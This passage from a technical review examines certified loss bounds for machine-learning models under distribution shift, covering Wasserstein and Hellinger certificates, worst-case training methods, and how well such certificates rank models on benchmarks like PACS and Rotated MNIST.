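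Mehra and colleagues respond that extra assumptions might give better certified losses, but the certificate would then cover fewer kinds of shift. They also say that a large gap doesn't mean the certificate is loose. That is correct if "loose" means higher than the true worst case over the ball, but the ball may still be a poor description of the domains where people will use the model.

Searching for real examples of the worst case would be one way to help decide between the readings. Researchers could take a large pool of labelled images from many places and select those whose features lie closest to the worst-case features. If the selected images came from a recognisable setting, such as one region at night, and the model did nearly as badly on them as the certificate allows, that would support the authors' reading. If no selection came close, the worst case would look more like an artefact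 of representation space.

The other is a large sample of real domains inside the ball. If a few of them had losses near the certified value, that would show that the danger is real. If none came close, the conclusion would depend on how many domains the researchers had sampled. By the earlier calculation, a failure rate of up to 5% would still be possible after 59 independent domains without such a failure.

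### Is certified loss a fair way to compare methods?

WM has a lower certified loss than G2DM on all four domains in the table, by a factor of about 2 to 5, but G2DM is more accurate on three of the four. There are several reasons not to conclude from the certified losses that WM is the safer method.

Each model has its own ball, and the two balls may contain different domains. The radii in the table can also differ, because the same paintings may lie farther from the sources in one model's representation space than in the other's.

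WM trains the features to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the sources, and the certificate uses the same distance. Mehra and colleagues attribute WM's lower certified losses to this. Bringing the sources together is still different from lowering the worst loss around them, and WM's advantage would be real if its features also brought unseen domains closer. But a certificate based on another distance might favour another method.

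Certified loss also depends on a model's confidence. Dividing all the weights and offsets in the final layer by a large number leaves the model's answers, accuracy, decision boundaries and normalised distances unchanged, but makes its probabilities more even. Its certified cross-entropy loss then moves towards that of a model that gives every class equal probability. G2DM's certified loss on paintings could fall from 11.57 to about 1.95 in this way.

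The actual losses suggest that confidence explains part of the difference. On paintings, G2DM makes fewer errors than WM but has a higher loss (1.16 against 0.82), which happens when a model is very confident in its wrong answers. WM has the lower actual cross-entropy loss on three of the four domains, but higher accuracy only on photos. On 45° rotations, G2DM again makes fewer errors but has a higher loss. Certifying the error rate would avoid this problem, because rescaling the final layer doesn't change the error rate. Mehra and colleagues give such a certificate for WM on Rotated MNIST, but their comparisons between methods use cross-entropy.

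Finally, the certified losses in the table require data from the domains they refer to. Cert-DG needs only source data and a radius, so it can compute certified loss at a range of distances without any paintings. But finding the certified loss for paintings requires their distance from the sources. Estimating that distance takes a sample of paintings and, under the certificate's definition of distance, their labels, and the same labelled sample could be used to measure the model's accuracy on paintings directly.

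The table also has no error bars. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the gap between 2.14 and 11.23, but it could easily explain differences of a point or two in accuracy, including G2DM's lead on 30° rotations.

### Training on the worst case

Since ordinary training doesn't try to keep the worst-case loss low, Mehra and colleagues also proposed a training method that does. Distributionally robust domain generalisation (DR-DG) can be added to any of the four methods. It repeats these steps:

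1. Find the nearest misclassified version of the source data in representation space, and set the radius $\rho$ to a chosen multiple $F$ of the distance to it.
2. Take a batch of images and move their feature vectors towards the worst case for that radius, as in Cert-DG.
3. Update the network to lower the loss on the moved features plus the original method's own training loss.

With 20 moves per batch on PACS, the extra computation added only about three seconds to each pass through the data. The main drawback is lower accuracy. The table shows the results for WM on two domains, with $F$ set to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on Rotated MNIST and to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on PACS.

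| Training | 45°: accuracy (%) | 45°: actual loss | 45°: certified loss | Art: accuracy (%) | Art: actual loss | Art: certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM alone | 65.59 | 1.21 | 3.76 | 73.24 | 0.82 | 2.63 |
| DR-DG, smallest $F$ | 61.12 | 1.24 | 2.02 | 71.48 | 0.92 | 2.21 |
| DR-DG, middle $F$ | 54.26 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 69.58 | 1.01 | 2.12 |
| DR-DG, largest $F$ | 54.46 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 74.23 | 0.88 | 1.53 |

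On 45° rotations, the smallest setting achieves most of the reduction in certified loss and lowers accuracy by 4.5 points. The largest setting reduces certified loss only from 2.02 to 1.77, and accuracy drops another 6.7 points. On paintings, accuracy first falls and then ends one point above where it started. That rise could be chance, since there is only one result per setting.

In 24 comparisons drawn from Mehra and colleagues' results for WM and G2DM (two methods, three settings and four unseen domains), DR-DG lowered the certified loss every time. It also lowered accuracy in 23 of them, and the average change over all 24 was a loss of 4.7 points. Mehra and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on benchmarks as not significant. By comparison, the best and worst methods in DomainBed differed by only 1.7 points in average accuracy.

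DR-DG also narrows the gap between certified and actual loss, which the authors say makes benchmark results more representative of other domains at a similar distance. But the gap can also narrow because the model gets worse on the benchmark. For WM on 30° rotations, the largest setting reduced the gap from 1.61 to 0.26, and about a quarter of that reduction came from a rise in actual loss. The equal-probability model is useless, yet it has no gap and its benchmark results represent every other domain perfectly.

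After training with DR-DG, corrupted images lie closer to the sources in normalised distance. The paper interprets this as better feature alignment. It could also come from a longer unit of distance, since training on worst cases pushes the decision boundary away from the source data. Either would be an improvement, but a longer unit would not mean the network had learned to ignore the corruption.

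Even with DR-DG, the certified losses do not guarantee an error rate below 100% on any of the four domains. That guarantee would require a certified loss below 0.69, and the lowest is 0.80, for WM on 30° rotations. G2DM's certified losses on paintings and photos remain above 8 at every setting. The training does what it was designed to do, but these results give little reason to expect fewer mistakes on an ordinary new domain.

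### Does certified loss predict performance on new domains?

Certified loss can guide the choice of a model only if models with lower certified loss tend to do better on domains not used in training or selection. No published study seems to have tested this directly. Later papers that use related ideas mostly judge models in other ways. For example, *On the Fly Neural Style Smoothing for Risk-Averse Domain Generalization* (2023), which shares several authors with the certification paper, measures how well models do on restyled and corrupted images when the models can decline to answer.

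Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization*, train on worst-case changes of style within a Wasserstein ball. Their full method beat earlier ones on five benchmarks, including PACS and VLCS. But it has other components, so the improvement may not come from the worst-case training, and benchmark accuracy can't show whether a low certified loss would have predicted it. Cheng and colleagues note that distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) has so far brought limited practical gains in domain generalisation.

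The closest test concerns distance rather than certified loss. *Test-time Assessment of a Model's Performance on Unseen Domains via Optimal Transport* (Mehra, Zhang and Hamm, 2024) proposes a score for estimating a model's accuracy on a new domain from unlabelled images. The method matches source images with new ones at the lowest total cost, where the cost of a pair is the distance between their features plus the difference between the source label and the model's prediction for the new image. The score is the average cost of the matched pairs, and a higher score should mean lower accuracy.

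They trained models on PACS and VLCS with ERM and calculated the correlation between score and accuracy in three situations:

| What varies | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| The new domain, for one model | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| The source data, for one type of network | −0.94 | −0.92 |
| The type of network, for one new domain | −0.62 | −0.40 |

A correlation of −1 would be perfect. The strong correlation in the first row is not surprising, because most of the new domains were copies of benchmark domains, made using 12 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Stronger corruption tends both to increase the distance and to lower accuracy. Even a strong correlation is compatible with the earlier finding that accuracy can vary by 15 points between domains at the same distance.

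For a single model, certified loss never falls as distance grows, so ranking domains by certified loss gives no information beyond ranking them by the same distance. Certificates could be useful for comparing different models, since their loss may rise at different rates. The closest evidence on this is in the last row, where the eight networks were all ResNets or DenseNets and the correlations were much weaker. Mehra, Zhang and Hamm did not compute certified losses, which might predict better or worse than distance does.

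A larger study of other theoretical quantities gives reason for caution. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) trained about 12,000 models with ERM on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS. They tested a classic theory that bounds a model's error on a new domain by the sum of three terms: its error on the source domain, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two domains apart, and the lowest combined error any one model could reach on both.

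The measure of distance between domains was a poor guide to which models would do well on the new domain. Its rank correlation with error there was about 0.15, compared with 0.71 for error on held-out source images. Adding one version of the measure to source error, with the same weights for every dataset, reduced the correlation from 0.71 to 0.36. Fitting separate weights for each combination of dataset and domains raised it to 0.75.

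Vedantam and colleagues explain how a model can do well on a domain that appears far from the source domain. Suppose the new images differ from the source images along one feature, and the classes differ along another. A classifier can then separate the two domains perfectly, while the original model still labels every new image correctly. Wasserstein certificates have a similar weakness, because a large shift parallel to the decision boundary increases the Wasserstein distance without causing any errors.

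The same design would work for certified loss. Researchers could train thousands of models, certify each one's error rate at a fixed normalised distance using only source data, and compare the results with errors on held-out domains. A model with more source errors has a higher minimum certified error, so certified error could predict performance on new domains simply because source error does. To allow for this, researchers would need to test whether certified error predicts which of two models with the same source error will do better on the held-out domains.

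## Can a certificate be computed without looking inside the model?

Cert-DG needs a model's feature vectors and final-layer weights, and the quality of its result depends on how well it searches for the worst case. The certificate of Weber and colleagues needs no search and no access to the model's internals. A user runs the model on source examples not used in its training and calculates the mean and variance of the losses. A formula then gives a certified loss from the mean, the variance, the maximum possible loss and a radius. The method works equally well for a model available only as an online service.

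The loss must have a maximum, $M$, which is 1 for the error rate. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so Weber and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon loss instead. It is 0 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, and rises to 1 as that probability falls to 0.

The radius is a Hellinger distance between distributions of whole examples, so $P$ is again the source distribution over pairs $z = (x, y)$ of an input and its label. The ball therefore contains the same domains for every model, unlike a ball in representation space. It can also include domains with different label frequencies. If the source has 50% dogs and a new domain has 51%, with everything else the same, the Hellinger distance is 0.007, whereas the Wasserstein distance in Cert-DG is infinite.

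### How does the derivation work?

Weber and colleagues adapted a method from quantum chemistry. Their version represents each distribution as a vector of length 1 and uses the geometry of three vectors to calculate an upper bound on the loss.

Take the square root of the density, $\psi_P(z) = \sqrt{p(z)}$, and define the inner product of two functions as the integral of their product. The squared length of $\psi_P$ is then $\int p(z)\,dz = 1$. The inner product of two such vectors measures how much the distributions overlap:

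$$c = \langle \psi_P, \psi_Q\rangle = \int \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,dz = 1 - H(P,Q)^2$$

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. For every $Q$ in the ball, $c$ is at least $1-\rho^2$.

Expected values are inner products too. Let $u(z) = M - \ell(z)$ be the amount by which the loss on an example stays below its maximum. Its source mean is $m = \mathbb{E}_P[u] = \langle\psi_P, u\psi_P\rangle$, and its variance $V$ is the same as the variance of the loss. Now put all the inner products of $\psi_Q$, $\psi_P$ and $u\psi_P$ into a table, known as a Gram matrix:

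$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c & a \\ c & 1 & m \\ a & m & m^2+V \end{pmatrix}$$

For a given overlap $c$, the only unknown is $a = \langle\psi_Q, u\psi_P\rangle$. The determinant of a Gram matrix is the squared volume of the box that has the three vectors as edges, so it can't be negative:

$$\det G = (1-c^2)V - (a-cm)^2 \ge 0$$

This means that $a$ is at least $cm - \sqrt{(1-c^2)V}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, also gives $a \le \sqrt{m\,\mathbb{E}_Q[u]}$. Combining the two gives

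$$\mathbb{E}_Q[u] \ge \frac{\big(cm - \sqrt{(1-c^2)V}\big)^2}{m}$$

as long as the expression in the large brackets is not negative. The expected loss on the new domain is $M - \mathbb{E}_Q[u]$, so a lower bound on $\mathbb{E}_Q[u]$ is an upper bound on the loss. Setting $c = 1-\rho^2$ and writing $R$ for the expected loss on the source gives the certificate:

$$C(\rho,P) = R + 2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}\,\sqrt{V} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)\Big(M - R - \frac{V}{M-R}\Big)$$

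It holds for radii up to the point where the bracket in the previous formula reaches zero:

$$\rho^2 \le 1 - \Big(1 + \frac{(M-R)^2}{V}\Big)^{-1/2}$$

At that point the certified loss equals $M$, so the certificate is vacuous from there on. At radius 0 the certified loss equals the source loss. The formula is a proven upper bound and involves no search, so it can't fall below the true worst case, as Cert-DG's result can.

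### What does the formula give for the error rate?

With the 0-or-1 loss, the source error $e$ determines both the mean, $e$, and the variance, $e(1-e)$. The certificate becomes

$$e + 2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}\,\sqrt{e(1-e)} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2e)$$

for $\rho^2 \le 1-\sqrt{e}$. For a source error of 10% and a radius of 0.1, the three terms are 10, 8.4 and 1.6 percentage points, so the certified error is 20%.

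The second column of the next table illustrates each radius with a shift of exactly that size. The source has two equally common classes, and only their frequencies change.

| Radius | New class frequencies | Source error 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64/36 | 2% | 13% | 20% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 77/23 | 8% | 24% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 88/12 | 17% | 37% | 46% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 99.6/0.4 | 44% | 66% | 75% | 86% |

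The certified error rises quickly even at small radii, because the middle term grows roughly in proportion to the radius. With a source error of 10%, the certificate becomes vacuous at a radius of about 0.83.

Weber and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the loss in the same way. With a source error of 10%, every domain within a radius of 0.1 has an error rate between 3% and 20%. At a radius of 0.3, the lower bound is 0.

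### What if there are only a few thousand examples?

The formula uses the mean and variance for the whole source distribution, but a user has only a sample. Centring the ball on the sample would not help, because a sample is a finite list of points, and any continuous distribution is at Hellinger distance 1 from it. Weber and colleagues therefore keep the ball around the full source distribution and replace its mean and standard deviation with upper limits. With $n$ independent examples, sample mean $\hat R$ and sample standard deviation $S$, both of these hold with probability at least $1-\delta$:

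$$R \le \hat R + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \sqrt{V} \le S + M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}}$$

Substituting these limits into both the certificate and the condition on the radius gives a bound that holds with the same probability. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the margins are 1.6 percentage points for the mean and 3.3 for the standard deviation. For an observed error of 10% and a radius of 0.1, these margins raise the certified error from 20.0% to 22.4%. With 2,000 examples, the certified error is 25.5%.

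The combined formula in the paper appears to leave out part of the margin for the mean. At radius 0 it gives the sample mean, which can easily be below the true loss. The version in *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) includes the missing part. For the error rate, a user can skip the margin for the standard deviation, since the upper limit on the error also limits the variance within the certificate's range. This lowers the 22.4% to 22.0%.

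### Why does the certificate rank models by source error?

The error-rate formula has a shorter form:

$$\text{certified error} = \sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt{e} + \arccos(1-\rho^2)\big)$$

To see why, write $e = \sin^2\theta$ and $1-\rho^2 = \cos\varphi$, so that the source error determines $\theta$ and the radius determines $\varphi$. The three terms of the longer formula then add up to $(\sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi)^2 = \sin^2(\theta+\varphi)$, so the certificate depends only on the sum of the two angles.

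This form also shows which distribution is the worst. Divide all possible examples into those the model gets wrong and those it gets right. The source gives the wrong ones a share $e$, and suppose that a new domain gives them a share $e' = \sin^2\theta'$. The overlap between the two distributions is then at most

$$\sqrt{e\,e'} + \sqrt{(1-e)(1-e')} = \cos(\theta'-\theta)$$

The overlap equals this maximum when the new domain contains the same examples as the source and changes only the balance between those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Every domain in the ball has an overlap of at least $\cos\varphi$, so $\theta'$ is at most $\theta+\varphi$. The certified error is therefore the exact worst-case error in the ball. With a source error of 10% and a radius of 0.3, the worst distribution makes each mistake about 4.6 times as common and each correct example about 0.6 times as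 common, so mistakes make up 46% of the data.

For a model with no source errors, the worst-case shift adds examples that the source never produces and that the model gets wrong, since there are no existing errors to make more common. These examples make up at most $\rho^2(2-\rho^2)$ of the shifted distribution, or 17% at a radius of 0.3.

In a later paper on fairness, *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2022) write that the general bound "has no tightness guarantee". This is true of losses with many possible values, for which the bound is generally higher than the true worst case. But no tighter bound is possible from the mean, the variance and $M$ alone, because a loss with only two values, one of them $M$, can have the same mean and variance and reach the bound. Two values are also enough for the worst case in other problems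 of this kind. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the example of Markov's inequality, which uses the mean of a non-negative quantity to bound how often that quantity can exceed a threshold.

At any fixed radius where the certificate is not vacuous, the certified error depends only on the source error and rises with it. The certificate is therefore useful for working out how high a model's error could get under distribution shift, but it ranks models in the same order as ordinary testing on source data. Weber and colleagues point out that their bound favours models whose loss has a low variance. This can matter for the Jensen–Shannon loss, but not for the error rate, because two models with the same mean error also have the same variance.

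### Does training on the worst case help?

Four years before Weber and colleagues' paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the same conference published a more general form of this result. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, studied balls based on any $f$-divergence. An $f$-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of their densities:

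$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(q/p)\big]$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. The squared Hellinger distance is one example, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with $f(t) = t\ln t$, is another.

Hu and colleagues proved that, for any such $f$-divergence ball, one model has a lower worst-case error than another exactly when it has a lower source error, as long as the better model's worst case is below 100%. In their proof, the worst distribution reweights the source examples. All the mistakes have the same loss, so averaging their weights leaves the total loss unchanged, and since $f$ is convex, it can't increase the divergence. The worst case therefore needs only one weight for all the mistakes and another for all the correct examples, so it depends on the model only through its error rate, whichever $f$-divergence is used.

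Their ball excludes any distribution that puts mass where the source has none, whereas the Hellinger ball includes some of these distributions. The difference matters for the error rate only if the source error is zero, because otherwise the worst case consists entirely of source examples.

Hu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that training on the worst case helps, even with the smoother losses used in training, such as cross-entropy. With unlimited data and no limit on the kind of classifier, such training still produces a classifier that is optimal for the source distribution. For more limited models with a single real-valued output, as in two-class classification, the result is the same as for ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives more weight to the hardest examples, including any with wrong labels.

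They tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using a KL ball and 50 random splits of each dataset. One method defined the worst case by reweighting every example separately. Another changed only the frequencies of groups, such as classes, and kept the distribution within each group fixed. The table shows the error rates, in per cent, for three of the datasets. The last three columns give the highest error when class frequencies change within the ball.

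| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | Examples reweighted | Classes reweighted | Worst class frequencies: ERM | Examples reweighted | Classes reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

Hu and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, eight with classes as the groups and four with subcategories. Reweighting individual examples gave a higher average ordinary error than ERM in all 12. By their theorem, a higher ordinary error also means a higher worst-case error over the full ball, which this training was supposed to reduce. Reweighting groups lowered the error under the worst group frequencies in 11 comparisons, but it also raised the ordinary error in 11.

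The group method can improve on ERM because two models with the same overall error can spread it differently across groups. If group frequencies change, a model that makes all its mistakes in one rare group can do worse than one that makes them evenly. The ball over separate examples does not capture this difference. The group method requires someone to decide which groups might become more or less common. Hu and colleagues suggest using the time or place of collection as a guide.

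Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that methods that repeatedly reweight the training examples, including some forms of DRO, end up close to ERM when the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data, as large neural networks often do. Adding a small amount of regularisation, a penalty that discourages complex models, did not help.

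### What did the experiments show?

Weber and colleagues computed certificates for four large models. EfficientNet-B7 classifies images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and DenseNet-121 classifies images from CIFAR-10. Of the two language models, BERT classifies Yelp reviews and DeBERTa judges how pairs of sentences from SNLI are logically related. All the certificates hold with 99% probability. Weber and colleagues present them as the first non-vacuous guarantees of this kind for a problem as large as ImageNet.

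Earlier methods could not handle models as large as EfficientNet-B7, because they needed limits on how sharply a network's output can change. This calculation uses only a list of losses, so the size of the network doesn't matter. A small model and EfficientNet-B7 would therefore get the same certificate if they had the same error rate on the same number of examples.

The method also covers the AUC, or c-statistic, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. If the inputs in each class shift by a Hellinger distance of at most $\rho$, the distribution of positive-negative pairs shifts by at most $\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$. For an original AUC of 0.95 and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the formula guarantees an AUC of at least 0.83 after the shift. Weber and colleagues computed these guarantees for classifiers that distinguish birds from horses, and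 for classifiers that distinguish water ouzels, a species of bird, from stoves.

Certificates were compared with actual losses on 100,000 new sets of class frequencies for CIFAR-10 and Yelp. These made some classes rarer, removed others and added classes that the model had never seen. All the actual losses stayed within the certified limits, but there was a clear gap between the losses and the limits. The paper gives two reasons for this gap. Random frequencies may miss the worst case, and the ball covered by the certificate contains many shifts besides changes in label frequency.

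Suppose a model has a 5% error rate on ten equally common classes. Removing one class shifts the data distribution by a Hellinger distance of 0.23, and the error can't rise above 5.6%, even if all the mistakes were in the other nine classes. Adding an unknown class that makes up 10% of the new data shifts the distribution by the same distance but raises the error to 14.5%. The certified error is 27% in both cases.

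Another test used a version of Colored MNIST in which digits from 0 to 4 are green and digits from 5 to 9 are red in the training data, and the colours are swapped in the test data. A classifier trained to separate these two groups learns to use colour, so it is perfect on the training data and fails on the test data. Weber and colleagues mixed training and test data in different proportions and found that the certified error was quite close to the actual error.

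This experiment nearly reproduces the worst case. If a share $1-\gamma$ of the mixture has reversed colours, the mixture's distance from the source is $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{\gamma}}$. For a model that is always right on the source and always wrong on reversed colours, the actual error and the certified error are both exactly $1-\gamma$. At a distance of 0.3, for example, both are 17%. The close match therefore shows that the bound can be reached, but not that it is usually close to the actual error.

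The same data shows why ranking models by source error is a problem. Suppose a second model recognises digits by shape alone and gets 2% of them wrong in either colouring. Its certified error at a radius of 0.3 is 29%, against 17% for the model that relies on colour. Ranking by certified error therefore puts the colour-reliant model first, although it gets every digit wrong when the colours are fully reversed and the shape-based model gets only 2% wrong.

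**Comparison with Wasserstein certificates.** For this test, Weber and colleagues used artificial data in two dimensions. Each of two classes had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the new domain moved every point by the same amount $\delta$. The Wasserstein distance is then the length of $\delta$, and the Hellinger distance is

$$H = \sqrt{1 - e^{-\|\delta\|^2/8}}$$

A shift of length 1 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.34. When this conversion was used to compare certificates on the same shifts, the Hellinger certificate was considerably tighter than two Wasserstein certificates, including that of Sinha and colleagues. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and both Wasserstein certificates were looser for wider and deeper networks.

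The comparison is fair for this dataset, but the result depends on how much each class overlaps its original distribution after the shift. If the classes had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, a shift of 0.5 would give a Hellinger distance of 0.98 instead of 0.18, while the Wasserstein distance would still be 0.5. The Hellinger certificate would then be vacuous for almost any model.

In *C-RAG*, Kang and colleagues applied the bound to Llama-2-7b, a language model, set up to look up related examples before writing an answer. The loss was one minus a score for how closely the answer matches a reference text. They tested the bound on four datasets, creating shifts by weighting some test examples more than others. The actual losses stayed below the certified ones, which rose linearly with the radius and remained non-trivial up to a radius of 0.2. Reweighting adds no new examples, so the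 test covers only the shifts that suit a Hellinger ball best.

### What if the domains do not overlap?

The main difficulty for domain generalisation is that the new domain often contains no examples like those in the source. Photographs and sketches, for example, are at Hellinger distance 1, where the certificate is vacuous even for a model with no source errors. If the model does make source errors, the certificate becomes vacuous at a smaller distance.

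Limiting the distance between the source and the new domain also limits the share of the new domain's examples that the source never produces. Even at a radius of 0.3, that share can be at most 17%, but in the usual PACS test such examples make up essentially all of the new domain.

Much smaller changes can have the same effect in data with many dimensions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number independently follows a normal distribution, and a new camera raises all of them by a tenth of their standard deviation. The formula for the artificial data then gives a Hellinger distance of 0.99. Real pixels are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but small changes to thousands of pixels can leave the two distributions with almost no overlap.

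Arjovsky makes the same point about $f$-divergences in general. In an adversarial attack, the altered images can be very close to the originals in pixels and still have no overlap with them. He also restates the theorem of Hu and colleagues for out-of-distribution problems and concludes that assuming a small $f$-divergence gives no reason to expect an algorithm to beat ERM. He explains that the ball is too wide. Any example might become more common, so a method can do no better than reduce errors on all of them equally, as ERM already does.

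Measuring the distance in representation space could help. The model's loss depends on an image only through its features, so the certificate remains valid if the radius is measured on features and labels. This distance is never larger than the one measured on images and labels, because passing two distributions through the same function never increases the Hellinger distance between them. It could be small if a network mapped photographs and sketches of dogs to nearly the same features.

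This would give up one advantage of the method, since each model would again have its own ball. It also works only if the features overlap. If another classifier can use the features to tell photographs from sketches perfectly, the distance is still 1, even if the original model labels every image correctly. The distance is also hard to estimate from samples.

### Which shifts does the certificate suit?

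The Hellinger certificate suits a new domain that contains mostly the same kinds of example as the source, but in different proportions. For instance, a clinic might start to see a larger share of older patients. Arjovsky describes the suitable case as one where both distributions contain the same possible examples but give them slightly different probabilities.

The proportions can even change a lot. In the earlier example, 90% of source images show daytime scenes and 10% show night. If the new domain reverses these proportions but the scenes themselves stay the same, the Hellinger distance is 0.63, and a model with a 10% source error has a certified error of 90%. The error could actually be that high, because the model might be right on every daytime image and wrong on every night image.

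Knowing the error in each group gives a much better bound. If the error is 8% by day and 28% at night, the source error is still 10%, but the error in the new domain is 26%. This calculation assumes that only the proportions of day and night images change. The general certificate also covers domains where the hardest daytime images become more common.

In their work on fairness, Kang and colleagues use this idea to compute a certificate. They divide the data into groups by label and by a sensitive attribute. They then find the highest loss that changing the groups' proportions can cause, considering only distributions that are within a Hellinger radius of the original and have the same label frequencies for every value of the attribute. If the data within each group stays the same, the certificate is the exact worst case.

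They tested it on six datasets, generating 30,000 new distributions for comparison, and found that the certified loss was usually close to the highest loss on any of those distributions. When the data within the groups could also change, they had to use the bound of Weber and colleagues inside each group, and the certificate became looser.

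## Do narrower assumptions give more useful guarantees?

The certificates discussed so far cover every distribution within some distance of the source, and most of them become vacuous well before they reach a domain such as sketches or paintings. Extra knowledge can make the bounds much tighter. In the example with day and night images, assuming that only the proportions changed lowered the bound from 90% to 26%. Other assumptions limit how fast the model's loss can change, or restrict the shift to a specific kind, such as a change of colour or a change in which patients get a blood test.

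### Limiting how steeply the loss can rise

Suppose that moving an input by one unit, while its label stays the same, never changes the loss by more than $K$. The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. If a new domain lies within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the source, some plan moves the source data onto it with an average move of at most $\rho$. Each unit of movement adds at most $K$ to the loss, so

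$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + K\rho$$

This bound uses the type-1 Wasserstein distance, which averages the lengths of the moves. It also holds for a type-2 ball of the same radius, because the type-2 distance uses the root mean square, which is never smaller than the ordinary mean.

With $K = 20$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the bound adds 1 to a loss that cannot exceed 1, so it is vacuous even for a model with no loss on the source. A Lipschitz constant of 20 is not unusual for a deep network. The simplest upper bound on a network's constant is the product of its layers' constants, which is about 58 for ten layers with a constant of 1.5 each. For the error rate, the constant is infinite because the 0-or-1 loss jumps at the decision boundary, so a user has to replace that loss with one that rises gradually and is never lower than it.

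In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) take the limit on $K$ from neural network verification software. Such software can compute a valid limit in time proportional to the number of weights, but the limit may be far above the true constant. Their version of the bound measures distance between inputs only and assumes the relation between input and label stays the same.

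That assumption is too weak. Suppose the correct label is 0 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for inputs above it, and the model always predicts 0. Its output never changes, so the formula gives no increase in loss at any radius. But if nearly all source inputs are at 0.49 and all new ones are at 0.51, a move of 0.02 raises the loss from almost 0 to 1. The proof goes wrong by comparing the losses at two inputs as if they had the same label. The bound is correct if every example keeps its label when it moves, as in Cert-DG.

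A simpler model can have a much smaller constant. Gokavarapu and colleagues consider additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, such as $\alpha x_1 + \beta(x_3^2 - \tfrac{1}{3})$ with features between −1 and 1. The first term changes by at most $|\alpha|$ per unit and the second by at most $2|\beta|$. They add these two constants, but the larger one is enough if the distance between inputs is the sum of the changes in the features, because a larger change in one feature then leaves less distance for the other. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the constant is 2 instead of 3. If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of prediction, a radius of 0.05 then adds at most 0.1 to the loss. However, an additive model can't use combinations of features, and recognising an object in a picture depends on combinations of pixels.

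### Smooth losses

The Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest place anywhere, even if no data lie near it. We can use the slopes at the data instead if we also know that the slope can't change suddenly. Let $G$ be the root mean square of the slopes at the source examples, and suppose the slope changes by at most $B$ per unit of distance. For a type-2 ball,

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + G\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}B\rho^2$$

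With $G = 2$, $B = 100$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the bound adds 0.225 to the loss, even if the slope reaches 20 somewhere else.

Sinha and colleagues use the same kind of smoothness to get a tighter certificate. If the distance penalty $\gamma$ in the dual formula exceeds $B/2$, it outweighs any upward bend in the loss. The function maximised to find each example's worst position then has only one peak, which gradient ascent finds, so the result is a true upper bound for the sample. A large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small radius, so the method works best for small shifts.

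The certificate was tested on points in a plane, labelled by their distance from the origin, using a network with hidden layers of four and two units. These were exponential linear units, which resemble ReLU units but have no kink. For shifts near the radius used in training, the certificate almost matched the worst-case loss on test data.

Sinha and colleagues also trained a larger network of this type on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It classified at least 99% of test images correctly, and the search had a single peak for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, the search could stop at the lower of two peaks, so a strict certificate would need a separate limit on the loss on those images. When they halved $\gamma$ to cover larger changes, the condition failed for more than 10% of the images. They describe their method as a heuristic at such radii, like other kinds of adversarial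 training.

The guarantee is designed for changes too small to see, so it leaves out most of what domain generalisation is about. It also does not apply to ordinary ReLU networks.

### How fast can the loss grow at each distance?

A loss can also rise steeply at first and then level off. Chu makes use of this by replacing the single constant $K$ with a curve. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest rise in loss that anyone can cause by moving one of the source examples a distance of at most $t$. The concave certificate uses $C(t)$, the lowest concave curve that is never below $\Delta(t)$:

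$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + C(\rho)$$

This holds because some plan moves the source sample onto the new domain with an average distance of at most $\rho$. Moving an example a distance $t$ raises its loss by at most $C(t)$. Because $C$ is concave, the average increase is at most the value of $C$ at the average distance.

For example, suppose the loss can rise by 20 per unit over the first 0.015 units and by only 1 per unit after that. At a radius of 0.05, the Lipschitz bound adds 1 to the loss and the concave certificate adds 0.335.

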